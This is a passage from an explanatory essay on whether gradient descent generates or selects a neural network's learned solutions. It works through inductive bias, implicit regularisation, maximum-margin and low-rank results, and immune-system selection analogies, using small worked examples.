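# Does gradient descent generate a network's capabilities or select them? Inductive bias and the origin of learned solutions

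## How a neural network is trained and where its biases come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. If $w$ is the full list of weights, the network's output on input $x$ is $f_w(x)$. Changing $w$ changes the function the network computes, even when the arrangement of neurons stays the same.

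A neural network's weights start as random numbers, so its outputs are noise at first. "Initialisation" refers both to these starting values and to the distribution they are drawn from. Training then changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples. By the end, the network may be able to sort photographs or write software. It is not settled whether training builds these abilities step by step or selects something that was already there, either in the random network or among the possible settings of its weights.

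### Loss, gradient and the stages of training

Training needs a measure of how badly the network currently does on its examples, and that measure is the loss. For examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, a common choice is the sum of squared errors:

$$L(w) = \sum_i \left(f_w(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

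$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Going through all the data for every step takes a lot of computation, so people usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The largest models use refinements of SGD. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model family that was trained mostly with an optimiser called Muon, with AdamW used for the remaining parts. Both reshape the gradient before each step.

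Language models go through this process more than once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pretrain a "base model" on a very large and varied body of data. They then refine it in post-training, either by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, has 16 billion weights and was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments, before several rounds of post-training. Post-training is therefore initialised with the weights that pretraining produced, which are far from random.

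Networks are trained to have low loss on the training examples so that they will have low error on new examples from the same source. A network that achieves low error on new examples is said to generalise. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, writes the test error as the training error plus a generalisation gap, which is how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data. A network that had only memorised its examples would have no training error and a very large gap.

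### More weights than data

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two weights and one data point. The model is $f_w(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which amounts to a single neuron without an activation function. The one training example has input $(1, 2)$ and correct answer 5, so a perfect fit requires

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

The weights $(1, 2)$, $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(-95, 50)$ all satisfy this, as does every other point on a straight line in the plane of possible weights. A setting that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution, so this problem has infinitely many. The data point gives no reason to prefer one over another, but they produce different outputs on almost every other input. On the new input $(1, 0)$, for example, the four listed above give 1, 5, 3 and −95.

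Larger networks are in the same position whenever they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than data. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that with $n$ weights and $d$ data points the zero-loss settings generically form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$, if there are any at all. Each data point imposes one equation and so removes one dimension. In the example, $2 - 1 = 1$ and the surface is a line. (The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and "generically" allows for a tiny nudge to the data.)

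*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gave strong evidence that real networks have bad interpolating solutions, meaning weights that fit every training example but fail on new ones. Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With every explicit safeguard against memorising switched off, the network fitted all the training images and still labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they changed only the labels, replacing them with random ones, the network again fitted every training image, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels could presumably also fit the true training labels while giving wrong answers on the test images, but ordinary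 training on the true labels did not produce weights that do this.

So something other than the data must determine which interpolating solution training reaches. Whatever makes a learner prefer one such solution to another is called its inductive bias. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any inductive bias would have no basis for an answer on a new input.

Language models complicate this picture because, as Xiao points out, the pretraining data far exceed what the model can fit, so it never interpolates. In his runs, the training and test curves stayed together throughout. The Instella model was trained on more than 400 tokens per weight. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) instead counts whole documents, because the tokens within a document are not independent, and by that count modern language models have hundreds of times more weights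 than documents. The situation may also be changing, because developers are running short of new text and have begun to train on the same data repeatedly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes the question of whether interpolation could become harmless, or even useful, for language models too.

Post-training data can also be too limited to determine a network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Such models have billions of weights, so most of what they do after fine-tuning must depend on the weights they had before it.

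### Where gradient descent ends up

In the two-weight model one can follow the dependence on the start exactly. Call the current error $e = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$. The loss is $e^2$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = 2e \cdot (1, 2)$$

The error shrinks as training goes on, but the gradient always lies along the input, $(1, 2)$. With a step size of 0.05, each step halves the error. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the weights go to $(0.5, 1)$, then $(0.75, 1.5)$, then $(0.875, 1.75)$, and converge on $(1, 2)$. Starting from $(3, 0)$, they go to $(3.2, 0.4)$, then $(3.3, 0.6)$, and converge on $(3.4, 0.8)$. Both endpoints fit the data point perfectly, but on the new input $(1, 0)$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 3.4.

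This happens because every step is parallel to $(1, 2)$. The quantity $2w_1 - w_2$, which measures position along the perpendicular direction $(2, -1)$, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. That value is 0 for the first starting point and 6 for the second. Together with the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, it determines the endpoint before training begins.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version. In a linear model, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only move within the directions those inputs span, and it converges to the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. If it converges, neither the step size nor the random choice of batches affects the endpoint. When it starts at zero, the closest solution is also the smallest, which is why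 the first run converges to $(1, 2)$, the shortest vector on the line. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) point out that nobody designed the algorithm to prefer small solutions.

A small solution can generalize worse than a larger one. If the true rule behind the data point were $(3, 1)$, the correct answer on $(1, 0)$ would be 3, and the run from $(3, 0)$ would come closer. Zhang and colleagues found a real example with linear methods on handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images raised the size of the smallest solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

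### Architecture, optimiser and initialisation

The starting point is one of three sources of inductive bias. Another is the architecture, the wiring that determines which function each setting of the weights computes. If the two weights in the two-weight model had to be equal, the condition would become $3w = 5$, and the only solution would be $(5/3, 5/3)$, wherever training began. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, impose a similar constraint by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The effect can be very large. On the same CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network with no such sharing and slightly more weights, 1.74 million. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but the plain one reached only 52.39% on the test images, against 85.75% for the convolutional one.

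*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining the class of available functions and the optimiser as selecting one of them. That is a good first approximation, but the architecture also affects which functions are easy to reach. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions of small language models. They tuned the shape of these curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained new models from scratch, which inherited only 128 numbers from the tuning. On all seven datasets, models with curves tuned to that dataset learned faster or ended up better than standard ones, while curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard choice on ordinary language and code. Teney and colleagues attribute the gains to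 good solutions becoming easier for gradient descent to reach. Their models had 40 to 120 million weights, and nobody knows yet whether the effect holds in larger ones.

The remaining source of bias is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a popular optimiser on which AdamW builds, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. In the two-weight example, the second gradient is always twice the first, so the division cancels the difference and both weights move by equal amounts. From $(0, 0)$, Adam travels along $(1, 1)$ and arrives at $(5/3, 5/3)$, not $(1, 2)$. The equal-weights architecture forced the same solution, so we cannot tell from the final weights alone whether the bias came from the architecture or the optimiser.

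An optimiser's bias can affect more than accuracy. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used SGD, AdamW or Shampoo to train small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Even from identical starting weights, Shampoo produced internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from SGD or AdamW. Its networks also forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues present these results to illustrate an argument, not as a systematic survey.

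How much the initialisation matters depends on the optimiser. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the overall size of the random starting weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every setting passed 99.5% accuracy on the training data, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending the training to 5,000 passes over the data barely changed this spread. As in the two-start example, runs that did about equally well on the training data differed because of their starting weights.

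Adam cut the spread to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it and reached 94.2%. That recipe included larger steps and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The two-weight model shows why weight decay helps. The start $(3, 0)$ contains a perpendicular part, $(2.4, -1.2)$, that the gradient never changes. Weight decay gradually shrinks this part toward zero, so the run ends close to $(1, 2)$. But Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights. A recipe that removes the effect of scale may still preserve much of the effect of the particular random draw.

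### Built, or available beforehand?

For the two-weight model, we can say exactly where the solution came from. The run that ended at $(3.4, 0.8)$ began at $(3, 0)$, so the initialisation contributed $(3, 0)$ and the updates contributed $(0.4, 0.8)$. But one could still object that the whole line of solutions existed as soon as the model and the data point were fixed, and that gradient descent only reached one point on it.

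In a real network, the direction in which an example pushes the weights depends on the current weights, so no part of the starting weights is guaranteed to stay unchanged. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports that no general rule like "closest to the start" is known for nonlinear networks trained on squared error. There is also evidence that the path the weights take during training may matter less than one would think. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that draws its weights at random from all those that fit the training data. This learner is impractical and uses no gradient, but they prove that it also generalises, given enough examples, if some much smaller network can explain the data.

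That result concerns what random choice could do in principle, while the experiments of Das and colleagues show that the details of real training can raise or lower a network's accuracy by more than 25 points. Both bear on whether, when a trained network can do something it could not do at the start, the updates built that solution or it was in some sense available beforehand.

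## What it means to select a solution or to generate one

Immunologists had a very similar argument about antibodies in the mid-twentieth century. When a foreign substance (an antigen) enters an animal's body, the animal makes antibodies, proteins whose shape fits that substance. It does so even for artificial chemicals that none of its ancestors encountered. Lederberg (1959), in *Genes and Antibodies*, contrasted instructive theories, in which the antigen carries the information for the antibody's shape, with what he called elective theories, in which the organism already has that information and the antigen only triggers production.

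The elective theory is now the accepted one, and it is called selection. Cziko (1995) reviews the evidence in *The Immune System*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*. The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne had pointed out two problems with the idea that antigens act as moulds for antibodies. Antibodies soon outnumber the antigens, and the body responds faster to a second infection even though it has cleared away the antigens from the first. In selection, the body shuffles gene fragments at random and so makes a huge variety of antibody-producing cells before any infection. The antigen binds to the few that happen to fit, and those cells multiply.

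In 1967 Jerne asked whether the brain might work like this too. "Perhaps learning is not learning either", he wrote, in a passage that opens Cziko's later chapter *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already proposed a similar process for creative thought in 1960, which he called "blind variation and selective retention". People produce ideas without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, stresses that Campbell neither required the variations to be random nor defined "blind" precisely. Campbell called the process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge", a line Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory*.

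### The two terms, applied to networks

For a neural network, the feedback is the loss and its gradient, or a reward. An explanation of a trained ability is selective if candidate solutions exist before the feedback arrives and the feedback only determines which ones are kept or amplified. It is generative if the feedback determines the content of the solution and no earlier candidate had that content.

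On the face of it, gradient descent does not select solutions. *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) distinguishes transformational change, in which each individual changes, from variational change, in which individuals stay the same and the proportions of the types shift. Gradient descent is transformational because it changes one network, with no competing networks to discard. Guess and check, which draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, is variational. The steps of gradient descent are also not blind, since the errors on the training examples determine their direction. The random batches in SGD add noise, but the algorithm does not try several batches and keep the best. Cziko accepts that some neural networks learn without blind variation, and adds that their architecture stays fixed until a researcher changes it by trial and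 error.

But a single network has many parts, and their influence on the output can shift much as the proportions of types in a population do. So selection could still happen inside it.

Repeated selection complicates the distinction between selecting and generating, because it produces new things. The antibodies made late in an infection bind better than the early ones, because the selected cells mutate as they multiply and the antigen then selects among the mutants. The final antibody did not exist when the infection began. Cziko criticises writers who infer that whatever gets selected must have been built in. By that reasoning, a mouse would have innate knowledge of human language, because mice share about 99% of their genes with humans. Any claim that training selected something therefore has to specify when the candidate was already present, for example at initialisation rather than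 one step before the end of training.

Philosophers of biology still disagree about how much selection explains. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) sets out the dispute. Elliott Sober holds that selection can explain why a trait is common in a population but not why a particular organism has it, because under different selection that organism would have had the same trait or would never have existed. Karen Neander replied that many traits depend on several genes, and that by spreading the early genetic changes, selection makes the later ones more likely to occur. Birch instead attacks the test behind Sober's argument. Suppose pale moths never live long enough to breed. If a dark moth's parents had carried the pale gene, that moth would never have existed, so by Sober's test the parents' genes do not help to explain its colour. That seems absurd. Still, Sober's distinction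 is useful for networks. A filter that keeps only networks able to read handwritten digits explains why all the remaining networks can read them, but not how any one of them gained that ability.

### What training might be selecting

People who say that training selects have at least five different things in mind:

- Whole functions. Random weights may produce some functions much more often than others, and training may pick one that fits the data from among the common ones.
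- Subnetworks. If one deletes most of a network's connections, what remains is a smaller network, and a few of these may be good from the start.
- Neurons or features. A neuron, or a pattern across several neurons, may happen to be slightly useful at initialisation and grow at the expense of the others.
- Regions of the loss surface. If the loss is a height above every possible setting of the weights, the first part of training may commit the run to one valley and leave only details to settle.
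- Sampled behaviours. A language model gives varying answers to the same question, and reinforcement learning may only make the rewarded kind more frequent.

One can believe some of these and not others. For example, reinforcement learning might only select among behaviours that pretraining had generated.

### Why mere existence proves little

In the two-weight model, the line of solutions existed before training only in the sense that every book already exists in the set of all possible books. Cziko makes a related point about *Macbeth*, which is a string built from about 35 different characters. Knowing those characters gives you no knowledge of the play. If the play is 100,000 characters long, a catalogue of all strings of that length would contain it. But its catalogue number, written in the same 35 characters, would typically also be about 100,000 characters long, so finding the play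 in the catalogue is as much work as writing it.

This suggests testing whether a candidate is present before training by asking if we can point it out with less information than it would take to describe the solution itself. "Neuron 4,012 already responds to dogs" would pass, but "Some setting of the weights recognises dogs" would not, because it doesn't identify the setting.

One can put numbers on this by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of $N$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a choice among $N$ candidates supplies at most

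$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of information about the task. The best of 5,000 random guesses therefore owes about 12 bits to the feedback ($\log_2 5000 \approx 12.3$). Whatever else is good about it must come from the distribution of guesses, which means from the architecture and the initialisation. Repetition raises the limit. A hundred rounds, each keeping the best of 5,000 variants of the last winner, can supply about 1,230 bits, which is how cumulative selection gets so far from where it began.

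In the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, a network memorised 50,000 labels drawn at random from ten classes. These labels contain $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits, and nothing about the network before training could have depended on them. The chance that any given initial network already matched all of them is $10^{-50{,}000}$, so no feasible number of random guesses would contain a solution. The feedback must therefore have supplied the content.

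The calculation changes if the candidates are subnetworks. Each of that network's roughly 1.65 million weights can be kept or removed, so it has $2^{1{,}650{,}000}$ subnetworks. That is far more than $10^{50{,}000}$, so one of them might in principle fit the random labels with no change to any weight. But picking it out would still require about 166,000 bits of information, all from the labels, so selecting from a pool that large accomplishes the same thing as generating a solution.

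True labels, by contrast, have a pattern. If random networks tend to produce patterns of that kind, a much smaller pool may contain a good solution. Only experiments can show how small the pool can be.

### Replacing gradient descent, and changing the start

Besides presence, there are two tests that require running an experiment. In the substitution test, researchers replace gradient descent with blind draws and a filter, and check whether the results are the same. If they are, the gradient may have been only a fast way of searching. In the intervention test, researchers change the initial pool and check whether the outcome changes. If they scramble the supposed candidate before training and the ability still appears just as quickly, the ability did not come from that candidate.

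A positive result on the intervention test is weaker evidence than a negative one. For example, the rescaling experiments by Das and colleagues show that the starting point matters, but they do not identify any candidate solution that training selected.

Substitution can mislead too, and the two-weight model shows how. Draw both starting weights independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and write the result using two perpendicular vectors of length 1:

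$$w = a\,u + b\,v, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1, 2), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2, -1)$$

This Gaussian has the same spread in every direction, so $a$ and $b$ are also independent standard Gaussians. Since $w_1 + 2w_2 = \sqrt5\,a$, the weights fit the data point if and only if $a = \sqrt5$, whatever $b$ is.

Gradient descent, which moves only along $u$, changes $a$ to $\sqrt5$ and leaves $b$ alone, so it ends at

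$$w = (1, 2) + b\,v, \qquad b \text{ standard Gaussian}$$

Guess and check keeps only the draws that already have $a = \sqrt5$. Because $b$ is independent of $a$, this filter does not affect the distribution of $b$, and the surviving weights are again $(1, 2) + b\,v$ with $b$ standard Gaussian. The two distributions are identical. (An exact hit has probability zero, so strictly one accepts draws within a small error and lets that error shrink to nothing.)

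About one draw in 3,400 has an error of 0.01 or less, while gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ with the step size used earlier reaches that error in nine steps.

The general result is called "sample-then-optimise". *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) credits it to Matthews and colleagues (2017), who proved it for linear models with more weights than data and no noise. In Bayesian terms, the initialisation is the prior, the distribution before seeing data, and gradient descent turns a draw from it into a draw from the posterior, the distribution left after ruling out everything that does not fit the data. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) derives a version for noisy data and for neural networks in which only the last layer trains. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cautions that real runs take finitely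 many steps and may stop short of the exact optimum.

So no statistical analysis of a large set of finished weights could reveal which procedure had made them. This means we can't always tell selection from generation by looking at outputs alone, even when the mechanisms are plainly different. Guess and check tests each candidate as it is and rejects those that fail, while gradient descent keeps adjusting the same candidate.

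Changing the initial pool makes gradient descent and guess and check give different results here. If $w_2$ starts at 0 and only $w_1$ is drawn at random, the only draw that fits is $(5, 0)$, so guess and check always returns it. Gradient descent goes from $(w_1, 0)$ to $(1 + 0.8w_1,\; 2 - 0.4w_1)$, so its endpoints scatter around $(1, 2)$, which is not in the pool. The earlier equivalence depended on the starting weights having the same spread in every direction.

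### Kokotajlo and Wentworth on ready-made subnetworks

The best-known selection story grew out of experiments on winning tickets, which are sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained alone from their original initial weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, interpreted the idea to mean that a large random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and that training strengthens it while damping the others so that they do not interfere. This goes well beyond the definition of a winning ticket, which only requires that the subnetwork train well.

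John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a random network contains anything like a dog recogniser, because there are too many possible functions. There are $2^{1024}$ functions of just ten yes-or-no inputs, more than $10^{308}$, and a photograph has far more inputs. Fewer functions can be computed by circuits of limited size, but the number of such circuits still grows exponentially with size, so the neurons of any real network can cover only a tiny share of them. Wentworth allowed that very small circuits, such as edge detectors, might be there from the start.

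Choosing the best neuron out of a billion supplies at most 30 bits of information. A finished dog recogniser would be among the billion only if roughly one random neuron in a billion were one. The size of function space does not determine how common dog recognisers are, because random weights produce some functions more often than others. Wentworth granted that dog recognisers are more likely than arbitrary functions, but thought the advantage much too small to matter.

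Others replied that the pool should be subnetworks, not neurons. The number of subnetworks also grows exponentially, and there are proofs that a random network only moderately larger than a target network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. Wentworth answered that such a subnetwork recognises dogs only once someone has deleted the other connections, and that choosing what to delete is itself a form of training. For example, if every pair of neurons in a network has many parallel connections, with strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, deleting the right ones can leave any total strength, and hence any circuit with that number of neurons. It would be odd to say that this network could already recognise dogs, since the dog recogniser was only one of the many circuits that deletion could produce.

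In practice, gradient descent also gets no signal to strengthen the subnetwork if its output is uncorrelated with dogs while the rest of the network is attached. The right candidate may be something between a single neuron and an arbitrary subnetwork, such as a weighted sum of existing neurons that responds to dogs, which gradient descent can find easily. Wentworth proposed looking for the tickets among the functions reachable by small changes to the initial weights.

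Kokotajlo's version requires only a "decent" subnetwork, and a lot depends on how decent it is. Suppose a billion neurons answered at random, independently of one another, on 50,000 photographs, half of which showed dogs. The best neuron would be right about 51.3% of the time, but it would do no better than chance on new photographs. Real random neurons respond to edges and patches of colour, so some should do better than that. But if the initial advantage is about this small, selection determines the starting point and most of what makes the final product fit develops afterwards, as with the late antibodies.

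## Implicit regularisation: the solutions gradient descent prefers

In the two-weight model, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point, even though the loss has no term for closeness. This preference is called implicit regularisation because it comes from the optimiser's path rather than the loss. How much the starting point affects the endpoint depends on the loss, how the weights combine and how large they are initially. The effect ranges from none to cases where training does little except reweight what the starting point supplied.

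### The maximum-margin separator

Suppose the answers are labels instead of numbers, +1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and a linear model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ gets every sign right. The usual loss for such problems is the logistic loss:

$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n\, w \cdot x_n}\right)$$

This loss falls towards zero as the outputs grow in the right direction, but never reaches it. So once every output has the right sign, gradient descent keeps increasing the length of $w$ for as long as training lasts. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of $w$, not its length.

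Many directions can separate the same data. For example, suppose the points $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ have label +1, and their mirror images $(-0.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$ have label −1. The direction $(1, 0)$ classifies all four correctly, but two of them lie only 0.5 from the boundary. The direction $(1, 1)$ also classifies them correctly, and all four lie 1.41 from its boundary. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is the margin, and $(1, 1)$ has the largest margin possible for these points.

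Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent always heads for the direction with the largest margin. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n\, w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

Here $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The theorem holds from any starting point, provided the data are separable, the fixed step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.

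This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by roughly $e^{-y_n w \cdot x_n}$. If two examples have outputs of 10 and 12, the one nearer the boundary is weighted about 7 times as heavily. When the weights have doubled in length, the outputs are 20 and 24, and the nearer example is weighted about 55 times as heavily. Late in training the gradient is therefore almost entirely a sum over the nearest examples, and so is the final direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, compares this result to the smallest-solution result for squared error, since each identifies one solution among infinitely many. With squared error, however, the initial weights permanently affect the solution. Here the data alone determine the final direction, so changing the initial weights does not change it, and by the intervention test the solution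 did not come from them.

Gradient descent approaches this limit very slowly, though. If the two-weight model starts at $(3, 0)$ and trains on the single example $(1, 2)$, labelled +1, every step is still parallel to $(1, 2)$, so the perpendicular part of the start, $(2.4, -1.2)$, never changes. The part along $(1, 2)$ becomes ten times as large only when the output reaches 60, which takes more than $10^{25}$ steps at a step size of 1. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like $1/t$ but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Vardi describes a related result for simple layered networks, where the initial scale can still determine which solution training has reached if it stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$.

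Soudry and colleagues also looked for this slow drift in a convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes over the data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, even though the training error started at only 0.07% and fell to zero. Over the same period, the loss on the held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers. An improvement of 0.2 points in one run is weak evidence about accuracy. The rising loss is more informative, because the theory predicts it and it would otherwise look like overfitting.

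The preference depends on the optimiser. In an example where Soudry and colleagues stretched one of the two input coordinates by a factor of 20, plain gradient descent went to the maximum-margin direction and Adam did not, although both classified every training point correctly.

The theorem is weaker for deep networks. Vardi reports that it extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Their weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximum margin, much as a flat spot satisfies the first-order condition for a minimum. That point need not be even a local optimum. The result also doesn't cover residual networks, a very common design, because they are not homogeneous. Experiments provide some support. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research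 should proceed, cites experiments by Lyu and Li on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR in which margins kept growing after the networks had fitted all their training data.

### Growth in proportion to size

Adding layers to a network can change which solution gradient descent reaches, even if it doesn't change which functions the network can represent. In the simplest layered network, each input is multiplied by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$, so its total weight is $w = uv$. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, so $w = u^2$, which covers only positive $w$.

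Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2u\,L'(w), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 2u\,\frac{du}{dt} = -4w\,L'(w)$$

In a model with several inputs, the same equation holds for each component, with $L'$ replaced by the slope of the loss with respect to that component. The negative of that slope is the pull on the component. In an ordinary linear model a component grows at a rate equal to its pull, but here the rate is proportional to the pull times the component's current size, so under a constant pull the component grows exponentially.

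Suppose two components have constant pulls in the ratio 2 to 1. If both start at 0.01, the second has reached 0.1 when the first reaches 1. If both start at 0.000001, the second has reached only 0.001 by then. In an ordinary linear model, the second would be at about 0.5 in either case. So a smaller start gives a sparser solution, one in which fewer components have any appreciable size.

In general, if two components start at $\varepsilon$ and the weaker has a fraction $p$ of the leader's pull, the weaker one reaches $\varepsilon^{1-p}$ by the time the leader reaches 1. A component whose pull is close to the leader's is therefore hard to suppress. With $p = 0.9$, starting both at $10^{-6}$ leaves the weaker one at 0.25, and reducing that to 0.001 would require starting both at $10^{-30}$.

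In the two-weight model, $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is always parallel to $(1, 2)$, so ordinary gradient descent from zero goes to $(1, 2)$. Gradient flow on $w = u^2$, from a start of one millionth for both weights, ends at about $(0.002, 2.499)$. More generally, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that as the start shrinks to zero, gradient flow on squared weights goes to the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm), provided that the limit exists and fits the data. Here that solution is $(0, 2.5)$, whose sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for $(1, 2)$.

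Growth in proportion to size is also how populations change under natural selection. If $s_i$ is component $i$'s share of the total weight, $g_i$ its pull and $\bar g$ the average pull weighted by the shares, then

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 4\,s_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation, with $g_i$ in the role of fitness. A component with an above-average pull increases its share, while one that starts at exactly zero stays there, as an extinct type does. So although gradient descent changes a single network and discards no competing networks, it selects among that network's components in a quite literal mathematical sense.

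However, this selection is from a modest set of candidates, the input coordinates, which existed before training. Picking one of 1,000 coordinates takes about 10 bits. Gradient descent produced the final size of 2.5, which was not among the candidates, by adjusting it until the error was gone. The fitnesses depend on the remaining error, so they change during training and all fall to zero once the network fits the data.

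Luck at initialisation has a limited effect when the pulls on two components differ. Suppose the component with half the pull starts ten times larger, at 0.00001 against 0.000001. It still reaches only 0.01 by the time the other reaches 1. With equal pulls, the tenfold lead would last indefinitely, which is why chance can matter so much between nearly identical neurons.

### Matrix factorisation and low rank

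The squared-weight model cannot form new features because its only candidates are the input coordinates. Matrix factorisation is the simplest layered model that can form them.

A matrix is a table of numbers. It has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of a single row, and rank $r$ if it is a sum of $r$ such tables but no fewer. In low-rank matrix sensing, as Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define it, the task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix $W^*$ from measurements

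$$y_i = \langle A_i, W^* \rangle$$

Each measurement is a sum of the entries of $W^*$, weighted by the entries of a known matrix $A_i$. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. If each measurement is a single entry of $W^*$, the task is matrix completion. The standard example is predicting film ratings, where rows are viewers, columns are films, and most entries are missing.

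Matrix factorisation means writing the learned matrix as a product, $W = W_N \cdots W_2 W_1$, and running gradient descent on the factors. This is a neural network with $N$ layers and no activation functions. If the factors are large enough, the product can equal any matrix at all, so the architecture imposes no limit on the rank. (Alexander and colleagues chose this setting for a proof that guess and check falls behind gradient descent as the network gets wider.)

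Consider filling in the blank in this small table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent directly on the four entries leaves the blank at its starting value, because the loss does not depend on it. Gradient descent on two factors, starting from tiny random values, fills in a number close to 4. With 4 in the corner, the second row is twice the first and the matrix has rank 1.

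Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 patterns whose sizes are called singular values. At the start the product is almost zero, so the error to correct is the table with 0 in the corner. Its strongest pattern has size 2.56 and lies along the direction $(0.79, 0.62)$; the other has size 1.56. Both grow exponentially in the product from near zero, and the stronger one becomes much larger. As it approaches full size, the remaining errors rotate it to $(0.45, 0.89)$, where it fits all three known entries and gives 4 for the blank. The weaker pattern is still close to zero at that point.

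The growth here looks like selection, but the pattern that won did not exist at initialisation. The first errors gave it a direction and later errors changed that direction. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived equations for both processes in factorisations of any depth. The singular values $\sigma_r$ follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N\,\sigma_r^{\,2 - 2/N}\, g_r$$

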